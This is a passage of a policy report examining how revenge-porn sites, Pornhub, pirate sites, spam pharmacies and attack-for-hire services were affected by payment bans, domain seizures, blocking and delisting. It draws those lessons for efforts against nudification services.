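IsAnyoneUp relied on advertising. Its owner, Hunter Moore, claimed over 300,000 hits a day and about $20,000 a month in revenue, much of which went on hosting, according to the BBC's *IsAnyoneUp's Hunter Moore*. After it closed, Moore said he had "zero in my bank account" from the site, Good Morning America reported. Nobody has published accounts that would show which claim was closer to the truth.

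Kevin Bollaert, who owned UGotPosted, made more from removal fees than from advertising. The site earned $800 or $900 a month from advertisements at one point, while victims paid him a total of $30,147.73 through a second site that offered to take their pictures down, according to the California Court of Appeal in *The People v. Kevin Christopher Bollaert* (2016). The fees equaled about three years of advertising income at that rate.

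IsAnybodyDown advertised two takedown services that charged $200 to $500, and its owner, Craig Brittain, secretly ran both, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Craig Brittain*. Visitors could also pay $20 to list a "bounty" for pictures of a particular person, and Brittain kept half of each reward. All this earned only about $12,000 over 17 months.

MyEx was a much bigger business. It charged victims $499 to $2,800, sometimes as an annual fee, and sold advertising. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) alleges that the company behind it took in over $4 million between January 2014 and April 2016. That is more than $140,000 a month, though the company traded under several names and some of the money may have come from other activities.

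### How five sites ended

| Site | What ended it | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| IsAnyoneUp | Its owner gave up the domain in April 2012 | Imitators |
| IsAnybodyDown | Its owner closed it in April 2013 | A second site from the same owner, with largely the same content |
| UGotPosted | Its owner closed it in 2013, during a criminal investigation | No known copy |
| MyEx | A lawsuit by the FTC and the state of Nevada in 2018 | No known copy |
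| Anon-IB | Dutch police seized it in April 2018 | A copy in 2020, probably run by other people |

None of the five sites closed because of a payment company or host. Moore said IsAnyoneUp had used more than 40 hosts. The lawyer Evan Brown once got a woman's pictures removed by sending the host a copyright notice, which worked because she had taken them herself and so owned the copyright. Moore then moved the site to another server, which made the next host harder to identify. The site's last host told the BBC that it did not make moral judgements about its clients.

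Moore handed IsAnyoneUp's domain to an anti-bullying site, which redirected visitors to its own pages. He said he could no longer deal with the pictures of minors that people submitted. Courthouse News reported that others soon registered similar domain names. WNYC's *Is Anybody Down?* (2012) described IsAnybodyDown as filling the gap, but that site had opened several months before IsAnyoneUp closed, so it was an existing competitor that may have gained users.

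Moore had paid a man to break into email accounts and steal more pictures, and in December 2015 a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison for hacking and identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Revenge Porn’ Website Sentenced to 2½ Years in Federal Prison*. He was not imprisoned for publishing the pictures. The sentence came more than three years after the site closed, so it can't explain the closure, although it may have discouraged Moore and others from starting again.

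Brittain told Vice that he closed IsAnybodyDown because of moral concerns. That is hard to believe, since he also ran another site with largely the same pictures. The FTC's settlement in January 2015 banned him from publishing such pictures without consent, nearly two years after IsAnybodyDown closed.

UGotPosted is the only one of the five with a report of what happened after a payment company withdrew. When PayPal closed the site's account, Bollaert began asking victims for Amazon gift cards, according to *Kevin Bollaert Convicted of Extortion in YouGotPosted/ChangeMyReputation Case* (2015), a blog post by someone who had been investigating him. The post also says he shut the site almost as soon as law enforcement contacted him. An investigator's affidavit, quoted by KQED, says only that he had "recently" closed it by a September 2013 interview, in which he complained that it was ruining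 his life. Both accounts make the investigation a more likely cause of the closure than the loss of PayPal.

Bollaert's removal fees allowed prosecutors to charge him with extortion. He was sentenced to eight years in custody and ten under supervision. On appeal he relied on Section 230, the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The California Court of Appeal rejected this defense because the site had required users to enter each victim's name, location and Facebook link, which made Bollaert partly responsible for creating the content.

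MyEx stayed online through several changes of supplier. In May 2013 its registrar, GoDaddy, passed on reports of under-age content, and the owner invented a Dutch contact and moved the domain to another registrar. By July 2017 a registrar in Panama held the domain on behalf of a company in the British Virgin Islands. The company that held the card account dissolved in July 2016, but the site continued for another 18 months. Its operators may have found another way to take cards, so this doesn't prove that the site could operate without card payments.

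The site shut soon after the FTC and Nevada sued in January 2018. One defendant settled for $205,000 but had to pay only $15,000 because he could not afford more, FTC (2018) announced. The $15,000 was about three days of the company's earlier revenue. A court later ordered the other defendants to pay over $2 million and banned them from the business. The order also required any company hosting a site for them to disable it on learning that it contained revenge porn, according to the FTC. A similar order against the operator of a nudification service would spare a host from deciding for itself whether the site was illegal.

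Dutch police investigated Anon-IB for more than a year before seizing it. BBC's *Revenge porn hub taken down by Dutch police raid* reports that they arrested three men for stealing intimate images and sharing them there, while DutchNews' *Revenge porn website owners, shut down by Dutch police, deny claims* (2018) reports five arrests. The site's managers denied wrongdoing and said they had never ignored a police request.

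Vice's *Someone Is Trying to Revive the Infamous Revenge Porn Site Anon-IB* reported that two years after the seizure, a site with the same name and appearance attracted over 1,500 posters in three weeks. Many asked for pictures they remembered from the original. Katelyn Bowden, founder of a group that campaigns against NCII, said that in the meantime the largest network of similar sites had never become as popular as Anon-IB. But she also said that these sites treated victims worse, because Anon-IB had sometimes removed pictures on request, while the newer sites moved them behind a paywall when the victim complained. The seizure may have reduced the audience for two years and still left some victims worse off.

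### What delisting could do for victims

In June 2015, Singhal, who ran Google's search business, announced in *"Revenge porn" and Search* (2015) that the company would delist nude or sexually explicit images shared without consent if the person shown asked. He called this a narrow exception, like the one for bank account numbers, to Google's general position that its results should reflect the whole web. Microsoft followed in July, promising in *‘Revenge porn’* to remove links from Bing and block access to the images themselves on its OneDrive and Xbox Live services.

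Delisting reduces the harm caused by searches for a victim's name. MyEx's pages often appeared prominently in those searches, and one woman told the FTC that she was about to start teaching at a high school, where it would take only one student to look her up. Victims most want to keep employers, clients and colleagues from finding the pictures this way, according to an expert on online harassment quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Google joined fight against revenge porn*.

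Delisting probably also weakened the extortion, since a victim has less reason to pay $499 if nobody can find the picture by searching her name. The $4 million figure for MyEx covers periods before and after Google's change. Monthly records could show whether removal fees fell, but the FTC has not published them.

Both companies acknowledged that the pictures would stay on the original sites. Regular visitors could still see them and send them to the victim's family. The victim also had to find and report each page, and few did at first. Microsoft received 537 requests in the first six months and approved 63 percent of them, according to Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far*. It rejected most of the others because they weren't about NCII.

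Image fingerprints have since made reporting easier. A victim can use StopNCII, a free service, to fingerprint a picture without uploading it, and participating companies look for matches (Engadget, *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*). This also works for AI-generated images, but only after the victim has a copy.

### Pornhub and the card networks

On 4 December 2020, the New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about Pornhub, which at the time let almost anyone upload a video. Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse, and victims who got a video removed and then found that someone had uploaded it again. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On 8 December, Pornhub limited uploads to verified users and ended most downloads, which had made it easy to copy a video before its removal.

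That was not enough for the card networks. On 10 December, Mastercard said its investigation had confirmed illegal content on Pornhub and ended the use of its cards there, and Visa suspended the use of its own. Four days later, Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders, which cut the number of videos on the site from over 13 million to under 5 million.

The timing suggests that the card networks had a large influence, but Pornhub also faced lawsuits, possible new laws in Canada and a public scandal. It made its first concessions while the networks were still investigating, when it had the most to gain by satisfying them. The mass removal did not restore its card payments. Visa soon resumed service for Pornhub's sister sites that showed only professional studio productions, but not for Pornhub itself.

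The removal was also an imprecise way to deal with NCII. Pornhub took down videos whose uploaders it had not verified, including a great deal of consensual material, and a verified uploader could still post a video of someone who had never agreed to it.

Mastercard tried to close that gap with rules that it announced in April 2021 and enforced from October. An acquirer serving an adult site had to make sure that the site:

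- checked the age and identity of everyone who uploaded material or appeared in it, and kept records of their consent
- reviewed material before publishing it
- resolved complaints within seven business days
- let anyone shown in a video appeal to have it removed

Pornhub survived without card payments because most people watched it for free and advertising funded much of it. Subscribers could still pay in cryptocurrency. In August 2022, Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments to its owner's advertising business, days after a federal judge refused to dismiss Visa from a victim's lawsuit. The ruling gave both networks reason to fear liability for what a customer did with their services.

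Pornhub kept a very large audience. It had 3.5 billion visits a month in 2020, according to Kristof's column. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, while the company said it had 33 million. Because the first figure counts visits and the others count EU users, they can't show whether the audience shrank after the removal. Later traffic is even harder to interpret because Pornhub began blocking visitors from some US states in 2023 to protest age-check laws.

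Pornhub changed because its owner had a business to protect. The company had offices in Montreal, hundreds of employees, well-known brands and executives whom the Canadian parliament could question, and it wanted advertisers and banks to treat it as legitimate. Civitai made similar concessions for similar reasons. Most operators of nudification services are more like the owner of MyEx, who registered the site's domain under a made-up name and an address in Amsterdam.

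### What lawful businesses lost

Performers who sold their own videos through Pornhub lost their customers' card payments in December 2020, even if Pornhub had verified them and everyone in the videos had consented. PayPal had stopped paying Pornhub's performers a year earlier. Many performers depended on several such sites, and a ban at one payment company could affect their work on all of those sites at once.

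In August 2021 OnlyFans, where performers sell subscriptions directly to viewers, announced a ban on sexually explicit material and blamed its banks. Performers protested, and OnlyFans reversed the decision within a week. They kept their accounts but had seen how quickly a dispute between a site and its banks could end their income.

In a 2023 survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the US adult industry's trade association, almost two-thirds of respondents said they had lost a bank account or another financial service because of their work. People who had lost one were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. The survey also can't separate the effects of the campaign against Pornhub from those of banks' much older reluctance to serve the industry.

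The American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FTC in 2023 that Mastercard's rules were harming lawful performers. Checking everyone's identity and reviewing each video takes staff, which a large site can afford more easily than a performer with her own website. Some of that expense is hard to avoid if the purpose is to prove consent. Refusing to serve any adult business does more harm to lawful performers and doesn't prove anyone's consent.

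The pressure spread to games with drawn and computer-generated characters in July 2025. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, then banned material that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them. It later restored free ones, which didn't need a payment processor.

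Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors had cited Mastercard's rule against material that could damage the Mastercard brand. A developer whose game was removed therefore had no obvious place to appeal. The games involved no real person's image, so removing them cannot have prevented any non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

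### How far officials can push card companies

Backpage was a classified advertising site that carried many ads for sexual services. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sent Visa and Mastercard a letter that demanded they stop serving the site and referred to the federal money laundering law. Both companies withdrew within days, and Backpage sued Dart.

In *Backpage v. Dart* that November, a federal appeals court ruled that the sheriff had probably violated the First Amendment and ordered him to stop threatening the card companies. An official may criticise a business and try to persuade its suppliers to leave, but may not threaten legal trouble to shut down speech that the official could not ban directly. Dart had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In 2024 the US Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about a regulator's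 pressure on insurers.

Visa and Mastercard did not return to Backpage after the ruling, since nothing required them to. Backpage made its basic advertisements free for a time and accepted bitcoin, cheques and money orders for extras. Prosecutors later alleged that it had customers send cheques to a post office box and deposited them through companies with no visible connection to the site. Backpage stayed online until federal authorities seized it in April 2018, almost three years after it lost card payments.

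The state attorneys general who wrote to payment companies about nudification in 2025 took less legal risk than Dart, because they asked for action without threatening anyone. San Francisco's later demands to Apple and Google were firmer, but they rested on a California law that applies to companies that knowingly help nudification services. An official who threatens a payment company without such a law takes the greatest risk, because an operator could argue that the official was suppressing speech. Courts have not settled how much protection, if any, a tool for undressing real people deserves.

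### How far the comparison goes

Some revenge-porn sites survived or were replaced, although they depended on an archive and contributors, as MrDeepfakes did, and so should have been harder to replace than nudification services. Brittain moved his pictures to a second site, and MyEx kept its archive when it changed registrars. Even the Anon-IB copy attracted contributors, using images apparently taken from elsewhere.

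Nudification services have even less to move than revenge-porn sites, so pressure on hosts and registrars should interrupt them for less time. The legal actions against MyEx and UGotPosted are more encouraging, because neither site is known to have returned after authorities reached its owner. But those owners were in the United States, and two of the five cases involved crimes that had little to do with publishing pictures. Nudification services don't usually charge victims for removal or break into their email, so prosecutors need laws against the tool itself.

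Losing card payments could hurt a nudification service more than it hurt the older sites. Pornhub and IsAnyoneUp could earn money from visitors who never paid. Bollaert could make UGotPosted's victims buy gift cards because they were desperate to get their pictures removed. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can give up if paying becomes awkward. UGotPosted's switch to gift cards is therefore weak evidence that nudification customers would follow a service to a new payment method.

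A payment ban on nudification could also do less harm to lawful businesses than the action against Pornhub did. Payment companies could refuse services that sexualise real people without their consent and keep serving performers who can prove they consented. The lawful businesses most at risk would be general photo editors, which could keep their accounts by adding a filter that effectively blocks nudification.

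## What does the research on online piracy show?

Nobody can say how many people would have visited MyEx or Pornhub if courts and card companies had not acted against them. Economists can answer that kind of question better for online piracy, the copying or streaming of films, music and books without the owner's permission. They have tracked browsing and sales before and after governments blocked or closed pirate sites, and compared people or countries that relied on those sites with others that didn't. They have found that blocking or closing sites can reduce piracy, but usually by a modest amount that depends heavily on how easily users can find the same material elsewhere.

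### How to separate the effect of a block from everything else

In November 2014, Britain's six largest internet providers blocked 53 piracy sites under a court order. Visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix then rose, but they would probably have risen anyway, because streaming was becoming more popular. A method called difference-in-differences accounts for this trend by comparing the change among people the block affected with the change among people it barely affected.

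*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records collected by software on the computers of 24,620 British internet users. The table groups these people by how often they had visited the 53 sites before the block and shows their average monthly visits to paid streaming services.

| Earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites | People | Paid streaming, before | Paid streaming, after | Change | Change minus that of the lightest users |
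|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 19,525 | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 | |
| 1 to 5 | 3,323 | 1.4 | 2.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 5 to 10 | 798 | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 10 to 50 | 852 | 2.6 | 3.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Over 50 | 122 | 1.0 | 3.2 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

After the block, the lightest users made 0.7 more visits a month and the heaviest users made 2.2 more. The block can't explain much of the lightest users' increase, because they had hardly used the blocked sites. Subtracting their increase from that of the heaviest users gives a rough estimate of the block's effect on the heaviest users, 1.5 visits a month.

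This subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the block. In 2014, the groups' visits to paid streaming were, but their visits to the piracy sites that stayed unblocked weren't, because heavy users were already cutting back slightly. Danaher and colleagues therefore conclude that the block reduced visits to those piracy sites but don't claim to know by how much.

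The two middle groups in the table gained less than the lightest users, which fits poorly with the idea that the block pushed pirates towards Netflix. The published estimate uses each person's monthly record instead of five averages, so it doesn't have to match the table. But a small number of very heavy users may account for much of the gain.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

An internet provider blocks a site by no longer translating its domain name into the address of its server. The site stays online, and its users can switch to another site, find a copy at a new address, or use a VPN. British courts can order similar blocks under the Online Safety Act.

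Danaher and colleagues also studied two earlier British blocks, one of The Pirate Bay, a popular torrent site, and one of 19 sites. Torrent sites help people download files from one another's computers, while cyberlockers store the files on their own servers.

| | 1 site, May 2012 | 19 sites, November 2013 | 53 sites, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80 to 95% | Down 80 to 90% | Down 88% |
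| Visits to other piracy sites | Torrent sites up | Cyberlockers down, torrent sites not down | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7 to 12% |

All three blocks kept most people away from the blocked addresses, but only the two larger ones were followed by a lasting rise in legal viewing. After the 2012 block, the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits to it from 231 a month to 12 and increased their visits to other torrent sites from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the lost visits. One visit can lead to several downloads, so these figures don't measure how much less these people pirated.

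Blocking seemed less effective in the Netherlands, where courts also ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay and related sites. In *Baywatch*, Poort, Leenheer and colleagues (2014) studied the result with a consumer survey and by monitoring torrent downloads. A small group of people said they had stopped or cut down, but the share of the population downloading from illegal sources did not change. Poort told TorrentFreak (2014), a file-sharing news site, that getting around the block took no more skill than pirating, and that regulators could hardly keep up with new copies of the site.

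The Dutch and British findings conflict less than they seem to, since blocking only The Pirate Bay in Britain also failed to increase lawful viewing. The Dutch measure also doesn't capture reductions in how much people download, because someone who goes from 20 films a month to five still counts as an illegal downloader.

Blocking many sites might work better because it frightens people by showing that the authorities are serious, or because users lose the sites they know and have to find and learn to trust new ones. Danaher and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on evidence from 2013. Several of the sites blocked that year were link sites, which list films and send viewers to the cyberlockers that store them. Visits to unblocked cyberlockers then fell. Fear should also have reduced visits to unblocked torrent sites, which didn't depend on those links, but those visits did not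 fall.

The blocks also happened in different years, which weakens the comparison between blocking one site and blocking many. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the 2012 block and was much better known by 2014, so some of the difference may come from better legal services rather than the number of sites blocked. For 2012 and 2013, the researchers had only averages for ten groups of users, and on their most cautious test the 2013 rise in paid streaming was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

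The gains were also small in everyday terms, since a rise of 7 to 12 percent meant one extra visit to a paid service per affected person every four to six months. Each study period ended three months after the block, so the effect may have faded later. The research centre behind the study receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, although the researchers say nobody outside the team had any control over the work.

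Further blocks may also achieve less than earlier ones. Smith, Danaher and Telang warn in *Website Blocking Revisited* that people who still pirate after several rounds of blocking may be spread over more sites or less willing to pay for films.

### Closing a site completely

In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, one of the world's largest file-hosting sites, and seized the servers that held its files. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) measured the effect on online film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Almost 17 percent of Spain's internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the shutdown, compared with under 2 percent in the United States. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most in countries where more people had used Megaupload, such as Spain.

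The researchers found this pattern, and they estimate that the shutdown increased the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks. The pattern did not appear in the same weeks a year later, so it was probably not seasonal.

The evidence comes from only 12 countries, and France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico account for much of the pattern in sales. Danaher and Smith measured purchases rather than piracy. The shutdown led to about 54,000 to 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week for three large studios, in countries where Megaupload and its sister site had about 24 million visitors a month. Most of those visitors evidently did not start buying these studios' films online. They may have found another pirate site, bought something else or watched less. Some other cyberlockers restricted file sharing after the arrests, so those changes may explain part of the effect.

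Closing kino.to in Germany had a less encouraging result. The site had about 79 percent of the German market for pirated streaming when police seized it in June 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, compared the browsing of 5,000 Germans with that of 15,000 people in France, Italy and the UK, where almost nobody used the site.

Former kino.to users made 27 percent fewer visits to pirate sites over the rest of the year, a small fall for people who had just lost the dominant site. Their visits were lowest in the first five weeks and then partly recovered. A new site with a similar name opened after four weeks, and by the eighth week the market had split roughly into thirds between that site, an older rival and 17 smaller ones. Across all the Germans in the study, visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent. Aguiar and colleagues point out that the next police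 operation would have to close several sites to have the same reach.

After kino.to closed, people who already used other pirate sites switched to them more readily than people who knew only kino.to. News coverage of the closure also helped some newcomers find pirate sites. Germans who had never used kino.to but read an article about the closure later increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. The increase came mainly from articles that named alternatives or told readers they had nothing to fear from the law. The figure is uncertain because only 100 people in the study fit this description, and anyone who clicks on such an article may already be curious about piracy.

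Overall, the closure of kino.to did not increase lawful viewing, as measured by visits to cinema websites, paid video services and DVD pages on Amazon. Germany had few good lawful streaming services in 2011, and Netflix did not arrive until 2014. The study covers only about six months after the closure, so it can't show whether one site later became dominant again.

The results for Megaupload and kino.to may differ because the sites held different things. Megaupload stored the files, so when it closed, many link sites were left with dead links. Kino.to mostly listed films stored elsewhere, with about ten links for each one, and a competitor could copy the list. The two studies also measured different things, and a study of German film revenue might have detected purchases that browsing records missed.

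### Cutting off advertising

Industry research from 2012 found that more than two-thirds of copyright-infringing sites got most of their money from advertising. The European Commission therefore persuaded advertising companies and trade associations to agree in October 2016 to keep advertisements off pirate sites. Joining was voluntary, but the Commission said it could propose a law if the agreement didn't work.

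*Follow the Money* (Batikas, Claussen and Peukert, 2019) checked which outside companies' code appeared on 392 piracy sites before and after the agreement. It compared advertising services with other services on the same sites that the agreement didn't cover, such as video players and comment systems. Relative to this comparison group, EU-based advertising services appeared on about as many piracy sites as before, on average, but the largest of them appeared on 42 percent fewer. The number of piracy sites with advertising services based outside the EU did not change.

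The 42 percent fall affected only a small part of the market. The largest EU-based advertising services had appeared on about 7 percent of the piracy sites, compared with 36 percent for the largest services worldwide. A site that lost one service could use another. Batikas and colleagues found no sign that fewer people visited the piracy sites.

The study can't show how much money the sites lost, because it counted connections between companies, not payments. The researchers also didn't know which companies had joined in 2016, because the Commission kept the names secret. Their average for EU-based services therefore mixes companies that had made the promise with others that hadn't.

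Police in London have given advertisers a list of infringing sites to avoid. No official evaluation appears to show whether the list reduced the sites' income or visits, but an advertiser that receives it can't easily claim not to know what the sites on it do.

### Moving pirate links down the search results

Search is the one area with a randomised experiment, which Sivan, Smith and Telang published in 2019. Danaher and colleagues report that, in the experiment, moving links to pirated films lower in the search results significantly increased lawful viewing of those films. Because people were randomly assigned to see different results, there is no need to assume that two groups would have changed in parallel.

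Research on books suggests the same. Danaher and colleagues also describe a study by Reimers of a company that found pirated e-books and had them removed from websites and search results. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15 percent. The study can't separate the effect of delisting the books from the effect of removing them from websites.

Both studies measured lawful consumption. Someone looking for a film may be content with a lawful copy if it appears first. A search engine can therefore redirect them without refusing the request, but it has no lawful copy to offer someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague.

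### Which findings apply to nudification services?

Film companies want pirates to become customers. Aguiar and colleagues concluded that closing kino.to made society slightly worse off, because viewers lost free films and legal sales did not appear to rise. Success is different for nudification, where the best result is that a user gives up and buys nothing. The 27 percent fall among former kino.to users would be worth having if it meant 27 percent fewer fake nudes.

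The same percentage probably would not apply. British pirates could turn to Netflix for £6.99 a month. Someone who wants sexual images in general can turn to lawful pornography, but someone who wants a sexual image of a particular classmate has no lawful substitute and so has more reason to keep looking. The lack of a substitute matters because lawful services may have reduced piracy more than enforcement did. In *The Decline of Online Piracy*, Quintais and Poort (2019) credit markets, not enforcement, for the decline. Dutch survey research cited by Aguiar and colleagues found that music piracy fell from 35 to 23 percent between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11 to 18 percent. The researchers attributed the difference to how people saw the price and availability of lawful music and video.

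Interruptions could be more useful against nudification than against piracy. Film pirates want something new to watch every week, so a replacement site that opens a month later can win them back. A teenager who impulsively wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may have lost interest by then. None of the piracy studies tests this, and a determined user needs to succeed only once to do harm.

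The advice to act against many sites at once probably applies to nudification too, because doing so makes a replacement harder to find whether or not a lawful alternative exists. But the largest British piracy block covered 53 sites, including major ones that users knew and trusted, whereas the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudification sites. Many offered free samples that let a newcomer test a replacement in minutes. Users can also turn to apps or Telegram bots, which a block on websites alone would not cover.

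The fall in cyberlocker visits after the 2013 block may be the most useful result, because it suggests that blocking the guides to a service can reduce visits to the service itself. The nearest equivalents for nudification are articles that rank the "best" apps and lists of working Telegram bots. Search engines could remove these from their results without waiting for a court, which would make it harder for users who lost one service to find another. Promotional videos and posts would still reach some of them.

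News coverage probably affects nudification services as it did piracy in Germany, since searches for one nudification app jumped after a British politician called for a ban on it. Authorities that announce a block or seizure can describe the action without listing the services that remain open.

Some of the larger effects in the piracy research came from laws aimed at users. According to Danaher and colleagues' summary of earlier work, a French law that threatened repeat pirates with penalties increased digital music sales by about 25 percent. A Swedish law that exposed file sharers to lawsuits increased music sales by 36 percent, but sales returned to normal after six months because enforcement was lax. Any effect of Britain's new offence of creating a fake intimate image could fade in the same way if police rarely use it. Nudification customers are also harder to detect than file sharers,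 because they deal privately with one website, while file sharing takes place on networks that investigators can monitor.

Somebody also has to keep paying for enforcement. British courts had ordered blocks on more than 125 infringing sites by April 2015, and the film and music companies that benefited could afford to keep bringing cases. Victims of nudification have no comparable industry to bring cases for them. A regulator, or internet companies at their own expense, would have to collect the evidence, obtain the orders and add new domains as operators moved.

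The advertising study applies least well to nudification services because it concerns a different source of money. When an advertising company leaves a pirate site, viewers can keep watching and may not notice, but nudification customers notice when they can't pay. That visits to pirate sites didn't fall is therefore no reason to expect a payment ban to fail.

The advertising agreement still shows the limits of voluntary promises. The largest European companies apparently kept theirs, but hundreds of others carried on. There are far fewer card networks than the 530 advertising services in that study, so a promise from Visa and Mastercard would cover much more of the market. It would not cover cryptocurrency or card payments that pass through a front business.

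None of these studies isolates the effect of losing payments. Megaupload sold subscriptions, and American prosecutors said it had earned over $175 million from them and from advertising. But it lost its files, its website and its income in the same few days, so nobody can tell what losing the subscription income alone would have done.

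## What happened when spam pharmacies and attack-for-hire sites lost payments or domains?

Two other kinds of illicit business give better evidence of what losing payments alone can do. Spam pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit software find customers through unsolicited email. Attack-for-hire sites charge customers to knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding the connection with traffic. Like nudification services, these businesses are cheap to copy, have hidden operators and depend on customer payments. Closing their payment accounts hurt them most when someone kept finding and reporting the new accounts they opened. When police seized sites' domains, many of the sites were back within days.

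### Tracing spam to three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) examined which supplier spammers would find hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the advertised sites. They sorted the sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and software into 45 affiliate programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. They then tried to place 120 orders. Banks authorised 76, and the company that issued the researchers' cards helped identify the seller's bank for each of these.

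One order for pills involved companies in at least five countries. A network of hijacked computers sent the spam email advertising the pills. The email linked to a domain registered through a Russian registrar, with name servers in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

Three banks handled payments for the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam messages, though their share of the money could have been higher or lower. One registrar was responsible for almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. Spammers could buy another domain from a different registrar for under a dollar, but the researchers found no company that would open a new card account in less than five days. The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes changed banks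 during that time, but the researchers had already seen all but one of the new banks.

### From a test purchase to a closed account

In late 2011 brand owners began using test purchases to get sellers' card accounts closed:

1. An investigator working for the brand owner buys something from the site.
2. The brand owner sends evidence of the purchase to the card network.
3. The network identifies the acquirer and tells it to deal with the seller, with fines if it doesn't.
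4. The acquirer closes the account, usually within 30 days of the complaint.

For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) made 429 successful orders from 40 affiliate programmes over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Whenever a seller stopped using an account, the team checked where its next payment to that seller went.

| Account that the seller stopped using | Number | Next payment went to the same bank | Next payment went to a different bank | No later order succeeded |
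|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints forced most pharmacies to change banks, but there is no sign that the complaints stopped more pharmacies from taking cards. Software sellers seem to have suffered more, though the software figures cover only 16 accounts, and some orders may have failed because sellers had learned to reject undercover buyers. The sellers' own messages also suggest that they were in trouble. In November 2011 one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone posted on a Russian-language forum that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed.

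McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened. Even a bank that liked risky customers had little reason to accept a seller whose account would soon draw another complaint. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and the pharmacies made more money and were better organised than the software sellers.

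Changing banks was still expensive for the pharmacies. Acquiring banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. In March 2012 one affiliate complained of masses of declined and cancelled orders, writing that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Some sellers also drove customers away while trying to keep investigators out. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. These complaints came from people with an interest in changing the policy, and McCoy and colleagues had no sales records to check the claims against.

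Other sellers found ways around the complaints. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products, because only a brand owner could complain about unauthorised sales of its goods. Pharmacies increasingly told the card networks that they were selling something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong business code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to close to 70 percent in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

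Disguised accounts were easier to close in one respect, because lying about the business breaks the card networks' rules and a bank could act on a report from anyone. Nudification has no brand owner to complain, but an investigator who can show that a supposed repair shop is selling fake nudes shouldn't need permission from anyone in the pictures to report it.

### When PayPal froze attack-for-hire accounts

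Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored the PayPal accounts of attack-for-hire sites for about six weeks from April 2014. They then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and looked for others. Among 23 sites that had been fairly stable, the average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. PayPal payments were unavailable 63 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, and seven of the sites closed.

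Small sites like these often close anyway, and the study had no comparison group, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. The owners of one defunct site blamed PayPal on its front page, though, saying they had been forced to pay for servers themselves. The study may also understate the damage, because its sample left out sites that never managed to use PayPal again.

Most of the remaining sites switched to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin, but few customers seem to have done the same. At vDOS, a large attack-for-hire site, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Brunt and colleagues calculated this figure from the site's leaked database (cited in Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019, *Booting the Booters*). Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

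Karami and colleagues found a similar reluctance to use Bitcoin. At a site that accepted only Bitcoin, under 2 percent of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two sites that took PayPal. The Bitcoin site had been in the news, so many of its users may have registered out of curiosity. But users mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal in 42 of the site's 225 requests for help.

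The vDOS result is probably the best available evidence that a payment ban could greatly reduce nudification sales. Suppose a nudification site takes $150,000 a month, all by card. If 11 percent of its customers switched to cryptocurrency and spent as much as before, and the rest stopped buying, its monthly revenue would fall to $16,500.

### Why the vDOS figure may be too low today

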